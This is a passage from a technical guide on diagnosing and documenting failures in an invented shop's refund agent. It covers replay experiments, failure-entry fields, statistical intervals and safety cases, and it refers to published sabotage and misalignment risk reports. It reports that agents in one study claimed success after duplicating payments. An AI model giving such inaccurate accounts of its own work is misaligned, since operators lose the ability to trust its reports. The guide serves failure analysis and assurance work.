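2. Replace the next action with a different one and give the worker its result.
3. Let the same worker, with the same model and settings, continue to the end.
4. Do the same again with the original action in place of the replacement.

The fourth step is a placebo. A model may succeed on a second attempt by luck, and the placebo shows how often. The effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates:

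$$\text{effect} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{new action}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{original action})$$

As well as changing an action, an investigator using *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) can replace a tool's result, edit the history, swap the model from some point on, or sample the same decision again. For the refund agent, the useful changes are to the tool's result (a confirmation or a timeout) and to the history (the full text or a summary).

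A full rerun can be hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a shorter test that stops at the next decision. It keeps everything before that decision fixed, edits only the text the model sees, and compares repeated samples of the decision. The shop could show the restarted worker each version of its memory and count how often it requests the refund, without making any payments.

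Replay has so far brought only a small gain in benchmark scores. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system to check its candidates, its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. But the score measures agreement with the experts' labels, so if a replay exposed a wrong label, the correct answer would count as a mistake. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, inserts one error into each run and records that error as the answer. This makes its labels more certain, but the dataset can't show how often natural failures have a single cause.

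### A two-by-two test of the refund agent

Changing one part at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two parts combine. The shop therefore tests the summary and the timeout in all four combinations (all details and figures are invented). The failure rates are lower than in its earlier trial because the shop has since revised the worker's prompt, and the worker must now pass a refund to an employee if the result isn't confirmed.

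Each combination gets 200 runs of long conversations. The worker has either the full history or a summary. The payment company's first reply either arrives or gets lost, and in the second case the tool times out and the orchestrator restarts the worker. The model, prompts, tools and test server stay the same, and the shop resets the order after every run. The table gives the number of double refunds:

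| | Reply arrives | Reply lost, timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0 of 200 (0%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Summary | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

If the two effects simply added up, the combination would produce about 3 double refunds, or 1.5%. It produces 30. The excess is called the interaction, and it equals the rate with both parts, minus the rates with each part alone, plus the rate with neither:

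$$15 - 0.5 - 1 + 0 = 13.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

In the traces, a worker with the full history sees its unanswered request and hands the case to an employee. When there is no timeout, the summary includes the confirmed payment. A worker often pays again only when it has lost both the reply and the record of its own attempt.

Both parts contribute to the 15% failure rate, so neither alone is "the cause". Restoring the full history would lower the rate by 14 percentage points, and preventing the timeout would lower it by 14.5. These reductions can't be reported as shares of the blame because they add up to 28.5 points, which is more than the entire failure rate.

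*Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values for interacting steps, and these do add up to the total. A Shapley value averages a part's effect over every possible order of adding the parts. The summary adds 0.5 points if it is added first and 14 if it is added second, for an average of 7.25. The timeout adds 1 or 14.5, for an average of 7.75. The averages sum to 15, but an engineer who saw only them might expect one repair to halve the failures. Either repair would in fact prevent nearly all of them. The four rates are more informative and take little more space.

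With 200 runs per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction is roughly 8 to 19 points. The interaction is clearly real, but the difference between one double refund and two is not meaningful. A cell with no failures in 200 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1.5%.

As in the earlier trial, the comparison can't measure the refund tool's contribution, because the tool accepted repeated requests in all four cells. An idempotency key for each claim would probably have prevented almost all of the 30 double refunds, even with the summary and the timeout unchanged. The shop can't stop the network from losing replies, so it should repair the tool first and then the summary.

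### Limits of replay

A model can respond differently to identical input, so one rerun proves little. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that redrawing an early decision also redraws every random decision after it, so a different outcome may have nothing to do with the step under test. Repeated runs and a placebo help, but rare failures still take many runs to study. A failure that happens once in 200 runs on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in 200 replays.

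Outside services are harder to replay. *ReplayRCA* requires an environment that always responds the same way to the same actions, and a payment company doesn't. The shop can't restore the company's servers to their state at the time of the failure, and a replay against the live service would send real money. Recorded replies work only until a change leads the agent to make a new request. A test server can answer new requests, though perhaps not as the real one would. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns steps where it can, such as those that run Python code, and predicts the results of the others. An investigator who relies on a prediction should label it as one.

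The model is often an outside service too, and its supplier may change or withdraw the version that failed. Unrecorded settings can also make a replay unreliable, as Anthropic's engineers found when an unrelated experiment hid the Claude Code bug from them.

A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drove its action, so quoting a sentence such as "no refund has been paid yet" doesn't replace the experiment. MAST includes a failure mode for agents that act against their own stated reasoning. Zheng and colleagues found a different kind of gap in small models when they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to identify the step where a run failed. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short traces, while the model's own answers were right on at most 14.3%. The classifiers learned from labelled examples and may have partly learned the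 labellers' habits, but the model's answers still left out much of the relevant information in its internal activity.

The investigator can test the worker's explanation by adding the first payment to its memory. If the missing record led the worker to pay again, this should stop the second request. If the worker still asks for 60 euros, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

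## Writing a failure entry and keeping it current

The shop now knows which conditions produce its double refund and which part to repair first, but that knowledge sits in traces, test results and a few people's heads. A failure entry puts it in one record that an engineer can find at three in the morning. The shop's first attempt might look like this:

> The agent sometimes hallucinates refunds.

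"Hallucinates" is wrong because the refunds are real payments. It also implies that the model is at fault, so an engineer who believes it will rewrite the worker's prompt or wait for a better model instead of fixing the refund tool, which accepts repeated requests. "Sometimes" could mean one conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, and "the agent" could mean any configuration since launch.

### What people who fix failures need

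Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008), in *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, surveyed developers on three open-source projects and received 130 usable answers. They scored each item in a bug report by the share of developers who had used it and named it among the three most helpful. Steps to reproduce scored 83%, stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when a program failed) 57%, and test cases 51%. Errors in the steps and missing information caused the most delay. One developer wrote that the biggest causes of delay "are not wrong information, but absent information". Bug reporters mostly knew what developers wanted, but few supplied test cases, which they found hardest to produce. An agent's operator has less reason to leave out evidence, because the harness can save a trace of every run.

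An entry for a silent error, where the result looks normal but is wrong, has to tell the reader where to look because there is no crash to alert them. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 3,037 reports from four open-source agent projects and found 255 bugs that needed both a particular model response and a harness that handled it badly. Silent errors were the most common symptom, occurring in 108 of these bugs. In one case, the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex summarised a long conversation but left out the edits already made, so the agent started planning the job again. No warning appeared, and the user had to compare the chat history with the files to notice.

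Version numbers scored only 12% in the 2008 survey, but they matter much more for agents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model version and how the user reached it, since one model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. Most of the forms identify the model only by name.

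The experts also disagreed about how long the form should be. People who report flaws want it short, while those who receive the reports want enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues' form has up to 30 fields, of which six are required. The shop could compromise in the same way by requiring only the behaviour, configuration, harm, owner, status and one trace to open an entry, and adding the rest as it learns more.

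The reader of an entry may also be an AI system that repairs code. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple coding agent with three different models on 441 ordinary software bugs. Of the types of information in the reports, a suggested fix had the strongest association with success. In a second experiment, on 65 reports that contained every type of information, removing the suggested fix made a significant difference, but removing the steps to reproduce did not. This is a reason to include a suggested fix in an entry, marked as suspected. The steps to reproduce still belong there because people need them to check whether the fix worked.

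### The fields and the reason for each

| Field | Reason |
|---|---|
| Observable behaviour | The on-call engineer searches by symptom and doesn't yet know the cause |
| Configuration | A reader has to know whether the entry concerns the system now running |
| Triggering conditions | A deployer can check whether its own use meets them |
| Steps to reproduce | Another engineer can confirm the failure, and later its absence |
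| Runs and failures | A count of failures without a total gives no rate |
| Harm and reversibility | The team can decide what to repair first |
| Contributing factors | Each one is a possible repair |
| Detection | Otherwise nobody can tell a rare failure from an unnoticed one |
| What to do when it happens | The engineer has minutes and may not know the system |
| Fix | A later engineer could otherwise remove it by accident |
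| Owner | Somebody has to act when a retest is due |
| Status | Writing a repair and showing that it works are different achievements |
| Retest after | An entry can go out of date without anyone touching it |

One fault can have several symptoms, and the first field should list them all. The Claude Code bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning also caused cache misses. Anthropic believes these misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. An engineer searching for "limits" would not have found an entry that listed only forgetfulness.

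*The anatomy of a great playbook entry* recommends writing the instructions for someone on their first on-call rotation, woken at night by a system they barely understand. It cites an estimate from Google's handbook on running large services that written instructions make repairs about three times faster. It also warns that exact repair steps are often a sign that the team should automate the repair.

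### The double refund in full

This entry describes the lost-reply scenario, and all its details are invented. The manual refund and the automatic resend have their own entries because they need different repairs.

| Field | R-014: Customer receives the same refund twice |
|---|---|
| Observable behaviour | The payment company's list shows two equal refunds on one order, minutes apart. The agent's closing email mentions one. The order record shows neither. |
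| Configuration | Record of 24 November 2026: worker prompt 15, summary prompt 6, harness 8.1, refund tool 3.2. Supplier's "standard" model, exact version unknown. |
| Triggering conditions | The conversation exceeds 40 messages, so the harness has summarised it. The payment succeeds, but no reply arrives within 20 seconds. The orchestrator restarts the worker. |
| Steps to reproduce | Load test script 31. Block the first reply on the payment test server. Let the restart happen. Count the payments. Expect about 3 double refunds in 20 runs. |
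| Runs and failures | At the production timeout rate: 6 of 400 long conversations (1.5%, 95% interval 0.7% to 3.2%) and 0 of 400 short ones (upper bound 0.75%). With a forced timeout: 30 of 200 long ones (15%). |
| Harm and reversibility | About 30 double refunds a week, range 14 to 65. Typically 60 euros each, at most 100 per extra payment. Two restarts could cause two extra payments. The shop recovers the money only if the customer returns it. |
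| Contributing factors | The summary omits calls without a result. The restart is automatic. The tool sends no idempotency key and accepts repeated requests. Evidence: traces and the two-by-two test. |
| Detection | A nightly comparison of the payment company's refunds with customers' claims. The agent's own report of success is not evidence. |
| What to do when it happens | Switch off automatic restarts and leave refunds on. Send unanswered refunds to an employee, who must not pay again until the payment company confirms that the first attempt failed. Save the trace. |
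| Fix | Refund tool 3.3 records each attempt and sends one key per claim. Summary prompt 7, which keeps unanswered calls, is in preparation. |
| Owner | Lead of the payments team; deputy: lead of the harness team |
| Status | Fix live since 1 December 2026. Not yet confirmed: no failures in 1,100 of 3,000 planned test conversations. |
| Retest after | Any change to the model, prompts, refund tool, memory, restart rule or permissions; otherwise by 1 March 2027 |

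The employee has to wait for confirmation because an empty search result doesn't prove that a payment failed. In one of Li's simulations, the delayed requests took between 40 seconds and two hours to go through. A rule that waited up to an hour before checking and retrying still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

The fix puts the key in the tool's code because a model may mishandle it. When every service in Li's simulations accepted keys, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key led to a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had carried no key did. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) found in *RetryBench* that wording alone can lead a model to choose the wrong key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key".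 Two other models chose correctly every time.

The entry specifies one key per claim because a key computed from the operation's inputs may not distinguish two claims. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends computing the key that way, and *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes the same design. If the inputs were only the order number and the amount, a customer with two broken lamps at 60 euros each would get one refund, because both requests would have the same key. The harness should assign a claim number when the customer reports the damage and store it outside the conversation, so that it isn't lost when the conversation is summarized.

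### From six failures to a rate

For this test, the shop let refund calls time out as often as they do in production, which is in about one long conversation in ten (invented, like all the figures that follow). It found 6 double refunds in 400 long conversations, or 1.5%. Another 400 conversations could easily have produced 3 or 10, so the entry needs a range as well as a rate. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, is

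$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95%. With $\hat p = 0.015$ and $n = 400$, this gives

$$\frac{0.0198 \pm 0.0128}{1.0096} \approx 0.007 \text{ to } 0.032$$

or 0.7% to 3.2%. The simpler textbook formula works poorly with so few failures. For one failure in 400 runs, it gives a range that starts below zero.

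The shop handles 2,000 long conversations a week. At a rate of 1.5%, about 30 of them end in a double refund, and the interval runs from about 14 to 65. At 60 euros each, the weekly loss is about 1,800 euros, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 840 to 3,900.

The 400 short conversations had no double refunds, which doesn't make their true rate zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the solution of

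$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For the short conversations, the upper bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. If the shop has 10,000 short conversations a week, the test can't rule out 75 double refunds a week, more than the long conversations probably cause.

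After the repair, the shop wants evidence that the rate in long conversations is below 0.1%, or fewer than two double refunds a week. The rule gives 3/0.001, or about 3,000 runs without a failure. The 1,100 clean runs so far support only a rate below about 0.27%. If one double refund occurs, the shop has to count it, because restarting the count after every failure would let almost any repair pass eventually. The shop then needs about 4,750 runs in total with no second failure.

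These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but test conversations often share a script. Li had only twelve task templates and therefore reduced the sample size before calculating the intervals:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the average number of runs per template, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the shop made its 400 long conversations from 40 scripts, with $\rho = 0.1$, they would give about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 0.5% to 4.2%, or 10 to 84 double refunds a week. Adding new scripts would therefore narrow the interval more than repeating the old ones.

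### Matching the test to real use

The shop has measured 45%, 15% and 1.5% for the same failure mode. The first two tests lost the reply every time, and the worker's prompt changed between them. The last test had timeouts in only a tenth of conversations, which lowered the rate from 15% to 1.5%. Each figure is correct for its own conditions, but applying the 15% rate to 2,000 conversations a week would predict 300 double refunds, ten times too many. A test with only short conversations could have missed the problem. AWS's *Reliability* similarly warns that agents can work perfectly in testing and become unpredictable when their context fills up.

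Forcing a timeout in every run is still useful because it produces more failures per run. If double refunds happened only after a timeout, 300 clean runs with forced timeouts would limit the rate after a timeout to 1% and the overall rate to a tenth of that, so the shop could avoid most of the 3,000 runs. But the two-by-two test also produced one double refund in 200 runs without a timeout, so that assumption is doubtful. The forced test is a good first check, and the published figure should be based on the longer test.

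The shop also has to decide what counts as a failure. Two of the wordings that Liu and colleagues tested led to no duplicates, but Luna recovered safely in 39 of 40 decisions with one and only 22 of 40 with the other, leaving the task unresolved in the rest. A repaired refund agent could likewise avoid double refunds by leaving customers unpaid, so the 3,000 runs should count missing refunds too.

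### Common faults in entries

When someone blames the model by default, the fix field usually contains something like "wait for the next model", with no experiment to support it. Developers attributed 39 of the 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues studied to the model. They merged a change to the harness for 62, and discussed another 116 without settling where a fix belonged. Users asked for or wrote a harness fix in 168. In one dispute, Codex had overwritten a user's changes, and the user suggested checking a file's version before each edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and the problem needed a solution "at the model level". The developer may have been right, but the study didn't test this. An entry should either include a comparison that supports blaming the model or leave the cause open.

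A missing denominator is easy to spot because the entry contains words such as "sometimes" or "several customers". If the failures came from real use and nobody counted the conversations, the shop can often estimate the total from its logs. If it can't, "6 known cases, total unknown" is better than an invented rate.

Engineers often write a failure's entry when they repair it, which leaves failures that are still happening off the list. The on-call engineer then has no instructions for them, even though the list looks reassuring because every status is "resolved". The team can check for this by comparing the list with a month of on-call notes and customer complaints. Any confirmed failure without an entry should get one that day, even if most of its fields are empty.

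Too many entries are nearly as bad as too few. If the shop opened an entry for every affected customer, it would add about 30 a week, and engineers would soon ask a colleague instead of searching. Cases with the same conditions and the same repair belong in one entry, with a list of their traces. Merging duplicates is better than deleting them, since duplicate reports rarely delayed the developers whom Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed and sometimes gave them useful details. Those developers had more trouble with overlong text.

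An entry goes stale when it names a prompt, tool version or owner that has since changed. The harness already records the live configuration for every run, so a short program can compare it with each entry and mark those that no longer match. A marked entry may still be correct, but readers should treat its failure rate as a past result until someone repeats the test.

### Ownership and retesting

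AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends a catalogue of known failure modes for each agent. The catalogue groups them into failures of components the agent depends on, breakdowns in orchestration, and disruptions of the business process, and each group has a named owner. The known failures become tests that run on every change in behaviour and block a release if results get worse. The team reviews the catalogue every quarter.

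The tests and the quarterly review are sensible, but having one owner per group would work badly for the double refund. A timeout is a component failure and the restart with an incomplete summary is an orchestration breakdown, so each group's owner could reasonably leave the repair to the other. Giving each entry its own owner avoids this. The owner should be someone who can change the part the shop repairs first, which here is the refund tool.

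A release test also can't include 3,000 conversations every time somebody edits a prompt. The shop can send the refund tool the same claim twice, which takes seconds and should always produce one payment. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut, replaying the recorded model response that triggered a bug instead of waiting for the model to repeat it. Both shortcuts test the repair without the model, so some changes need more:

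| Change | How it could affect the double refund | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version opens a second claim for the same lamp, which gets a new key | Forced timeouts, then the full test |
| Prompt | The worker no longer passes unanswered refunds to an employee | Forced timeouts |
| Tool | The payment company remembers keys for a shorter time | Same claim twice, before and after the keys expire |
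| Memory | The harness summarises after 20 messages, so more conversations meet the conditions | Full test, with a new definition of "long" |
| Restart rule | The orchestrator waits 10 seconds instead of 20, so timeouts become more common | Full test at the new timeout rate |
| Permission | The refund limit rises from 100 to 500 euros | Limit check; recalculate the harm |

Even small changes can affect a system's behavior. Luna's choice of key depended on how one line described an invalid alternative. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever the system prompt changes. It also plans to gradually roll out changes that might make the product less capable, and wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have.

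Because some changes leave no sign, the entry needs a retest date as well as a list of triggers. Liu and colleagues, for example, requested each model by name and received the same name back, but they could not confirm from their logs that the supplier had kept the model unchanged.

### A public version

Longpre and colleagues' form asks early on whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. For the double refund the answer is yes, and the full entry would help a dishonest customer. It gives the message count, the time limit and a way to reproduce the failure, and it reveals that the shop looks for duplicates only at night. A public version can leave all of this out:

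> In long conversations, our service agent could pay the same refund twice. In tests before the fix, this happened in 6 of 400 long conversations and none of 400 short ones. A fix has been live since 1 December 2026, and we are still testing it.

The rate, the harm and the status stay in the entry because they help a customer or deployer much more than they help an attacker. A business that runs the same agent also needs the triggering conditions, so that it can switch off restarts or check its own payments. The shop can send that business the triggering conditions privately before publishing anything.

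The internal entry should record whether the flaw is already public or soon will be, because withholding details helps only while they are secret. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports want this information, yet only two of the 12 systems collect it. If a customer has already posted the trick on a forum, the shop should switch off restarts at once and publish whatever other businesses need to protect themselves.

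Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws is a target for attackers. Their system doesn't store the reports it helps people write. The shop needs to keep its entries, but it can restrict access to the test scripts and detection rules while letting every engineer see the symptoms and instructions. Each restricted field should have a date when the owner reconsiders the restriction. For the double refund, that could be the day the 3,000th test conversation finishes without a second payment.

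## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

An engineer can learn from entry R-014 how often the refund agent pays twice and what to do when it happens. The entry doesn't settle whether the shop should keep the agent running, since two people can read the same failure rate and disagree about whether it is low enough. A safety case is a written argument that it is. The author has to supply:

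- a **claim**, such as a limit on what double refunds cost;
- **evidence**, such as test results and payment records;
- an **argument** that explains why the evidence supports the claim;
- the **assumptions** that the argument needs but does not prove;
- the **defeaters**, which are reasons the argument might fail.

The burden of proof is on the author. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a practice in which the reader treats the system as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A list of passed tests or proof that the developer followed its own procedures is therefore not enough for a safety case. The author also has to explain why the tests and procedures make the outcome acceptable.

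### Origins and notation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Energy and transport regulators had traditionally given companies design rules to follow. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases spread as the alternative, and British regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992.

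Authors often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Kelly developed in 1998. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists six types of element: goals, strategies, contexts, justifications, assumptions and solutions. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. Lines run down from the top goal through the strategies and smaller goals to the solutions. In an example from *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), the strategy is "Argument over each identified hazard", and one smaller goal is the claim that hazard H1 has been eliminated.

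Suppose the shop has finished its 3,000 test conversations without a double refund, and its finance manager will accept losses of up to 500 euros a week. The safety case could then look like this (all of its figures are invented):

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Double refunds cost the shop less than 500 euros a week |
| Context | The configuration with refund tool 3.3; 2,000 long conversations a week |
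| Justification | Checking every refund by hand would cost more than 500 euros a week |
| Strategy | Multiply the failure rate by the number of conversations and the size of a refund |
| Goal 2 | Fewer than 0.1% of long conversations end in a double refund |
| Solution for goal 2 | Test report: 3,000 long conversations, no double refunds |
| Goal 3 | A double refund costs 40 euros on average |
| Solution for goal 3 | Payment records: average of all refunds in the past year |
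| Assumptions | Real conversations resemble the test; double refunds are of average size |

The strategy gives

$$0.001 \times 2{,}000 \times 40 = 80$$

so double refunds should cost at most 80 euros a week, less than a sixth of the limit. Leaving out the strategy is a common mistake. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety argument in which evidence stands directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them.

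### The assumptions behind the 80 euros

A reader should ask how wrong each assumption would have to be before the loss reached 500 euros.

| Assumption | Effect if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| A double refund costs 40 euros | Entry R-014 gives 60 euros as typical, which makes 120 euros a week. If each failure caused two extra payments of 100 euros, the loss would be 400 euros. |
| There are 2,000 long conversations a week | The shop would need 12,500 to reach the limit. |
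| A tenth of long conversations have a timeout | If every one did, the failure rate could be ten times as high and the loss 800 euros. |
| The agent can refund at most 100 euros | With a limit of 500 euros, two double refunds could cost 1,000 euros. |
| Short conversations cause no double refunds | The loss could be more than 3,000 euros. |

The last row is a defeater that doesn't show up in the calculation. Goal 1 covers all double refunds, but goal 2 covers only those in long conversations. The shop's one test of short conversations can't rule out 75 double refunds in a week of 10,000 such conversations, which would cost the shop 3,000 euros. The repaired refund tool should protect short conversations too, so the real loss may well be close to zero, but the shop hasn't shown that it is.

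The shop could limit goal 1 to long conversations, but that would only partly answer the finance manager's question. It could instead test 3,000 short conversations. If none failed, short conversations would account for at most about 10 double refunds a week, or 400 euros at 40 euros per refund. Adding long conversations would bring the weekly total to 480 euros. At 60 euros per refund, the total would be 720 euros. Refund size therefore determines whether the total stays under 500 euros, though it hardly mattered when the case covered only long conversations. Testing about 4,750 short conversations without a failure would bring the total under 500 euros even at 60 euros per refund.

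The test also leaves out refunds that employees make by hand. A fuller case would use the strategy from the GSN example, with one goal for each scenario in the hazard analysis.

### When two safeguards fail together

Suppose the shop adds two checks that look for an earlier refund before any money moves, and each misses 5% of duplicate requests. It is tempting to multiply:

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

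or 0.25%. That is correct only if the checks fail independently. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

where the last term is the share of the first check's misses that the second check misses too. If both checks search the shop's own order records, neither will find a refund that an employee made on the payment company's website. They could then miss exactly the same requests, and the joint rate would be 5%, twenty times the hoped-for figure. With 30 duplicate requests a week, the shop would pay about 78 of them a year instead of 4.

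The shop can measure the last term by staging 2,000 duplicate requests from the full range of scenarios, collecting the hundred or so that the first check misses, and running the second check on those. If the second check misses about five of them, the two checks are close to independent. If it misses 80, it adds little to the first. A second check that searches the payment company's list instead of the order records would probably catch more.

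Anthropic had a failure of this type in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem. Multiplying the failure rates of blocking and logging would therefore have badly underestimated the chance of losing both. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, had staff read the ones that looked most suspicious, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

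Pieces of evidence can share a fault in the same way. The shop's 3,000 conversations and its quick test that sent one claim twice both used the payment company's test server. If the live server treats repeated keys differently, both results are wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers safety arguments for robots, warns against pooling evidence without checking for such common causes.

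### Proposals and published reports for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an early, detailed plan for arguing that the risk from an advanced AI system is acceptable. The developer describes everything it will deploy, including people and ordinary software, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. After justifying its assumptions about the setting, it divides the system into subsystems and assesses what each could do alone. It then assesses what the subsystems could do together, and an analyst might find the double refund at this step.

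The plan is meant for catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, and parts of it apply only to them. Developers of current models can often argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. The shop can't make a similar argument about its agent, because any agent that can pay a refund can pay it twice.

Buhl and colleagues also focus on catastrophe, but any deployer could use their way of allowing for improvements after testing. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer assumes that prompts and harnesses will improve for a year after the tests and leaves a margin for those improvements. Once the improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument that covers the whole system in its setting, for narrow AI as well as the most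 advanced models.

Feakins and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the BIG argument, think much of the AI work uses the term "safety case" without following the practice. AI developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. In aviation, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests are only one part of it. The refund case above has the same weakness as the AI work, because its main evidence is a clean test. A stronger version would also explain how the refund tool's design prevents a second payment.

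*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional safety cases need clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that AI agents have none of these. This is a bigger problem for a general assistant than for a refund agent with three tools.

The closest published examples for AI that acts on its own are Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models in use in summer 2025 and put the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a broader report on several types of catastrophic risk in February 2026, and another followed in August. A shop can learn from the form of these arguments, but they contain no claims about duplicate payments.

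The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic had not considered its contractor platforms in February, when the filters there were off, and it now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low. It also raised its current estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, which it attributes to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but for half a year anyone who relied on the February report was relying on an argument that left out the contractor platforms.

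### The search for confirming evidence

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm that assumption and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

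Nancy Leveson, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, argued in 2011 that the format itself encourages this mistake. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. She recommends asking analysts to find ways the system could be unsafe instead. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a decision already made. They relate it to a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects writing safety cases to be bad for researchers' thinking and would prefer them to concentrate on gathering evidence.

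One reply is to have outsiders look for flaws in the argument. Anthropic's February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed that part of the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

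METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's sabotage report for the same model. It accepted that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak, and said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An absence of incidents is useful evidence only if somebody would have noticed one, and Anthropic's unlogged contractor conversations show that this isn't guaranteed.

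Reviewers also need to be independent. For the August report, Anthropic had one of its Claude models review the draft using internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the review contained a note about the conflict of interest and a criticism that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism, which is more than many companies would do. But a model's review of an assessment of closely related models can't replace an outside audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand such an audit but had not done so.

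Another reply is to write the defeaters into the case. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way of recording and managing them. The shop's list could begin like this (the details are invented):

| Defeater | What it attacks | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment company forgets a key after 24 hours, and the agent retries later | Goal 2 | The tool also checks its own record of attempts | Tested, no second payment |
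| The live server treats repeated keys differently from the test server | The test report | Send a one-cent refund twice to the shop's own account | Open |
| Short conversations are missing | The step from goal 2 to goal 1 | Test 4,750 short conversations | Open |

Someone who sees two open rows can decide whether to wait, accept the doubt or narrow the claim. A list with every row closed deserves some suspicion, particularly if one person wrote both the case and the defeaters, because it is easy to think of objections you can already answer.

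Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes defeaters central. Authors must search for doubts, resolve them and record how they did so. The aim is a justification that no realistic new information would overturn. Authors must also ask whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false. The refund agent's own reports of success fail this test, because Li's agents usually reported success even after duplicating an action. The nightly comparison with the payment company's list passes, because a double refund would appear on that list.

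Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend a separate "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a reviewer can weigh the two as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that safety authorities, including the British defence ministry, have considered and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. That history is a reason for caution about making risk cases a regulatory requirement, but only a weak reason for the shop not to ask a colleague to spend an afternoon arguing that the agent will lose more than 500 euros a week.

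### Updating the case after launch

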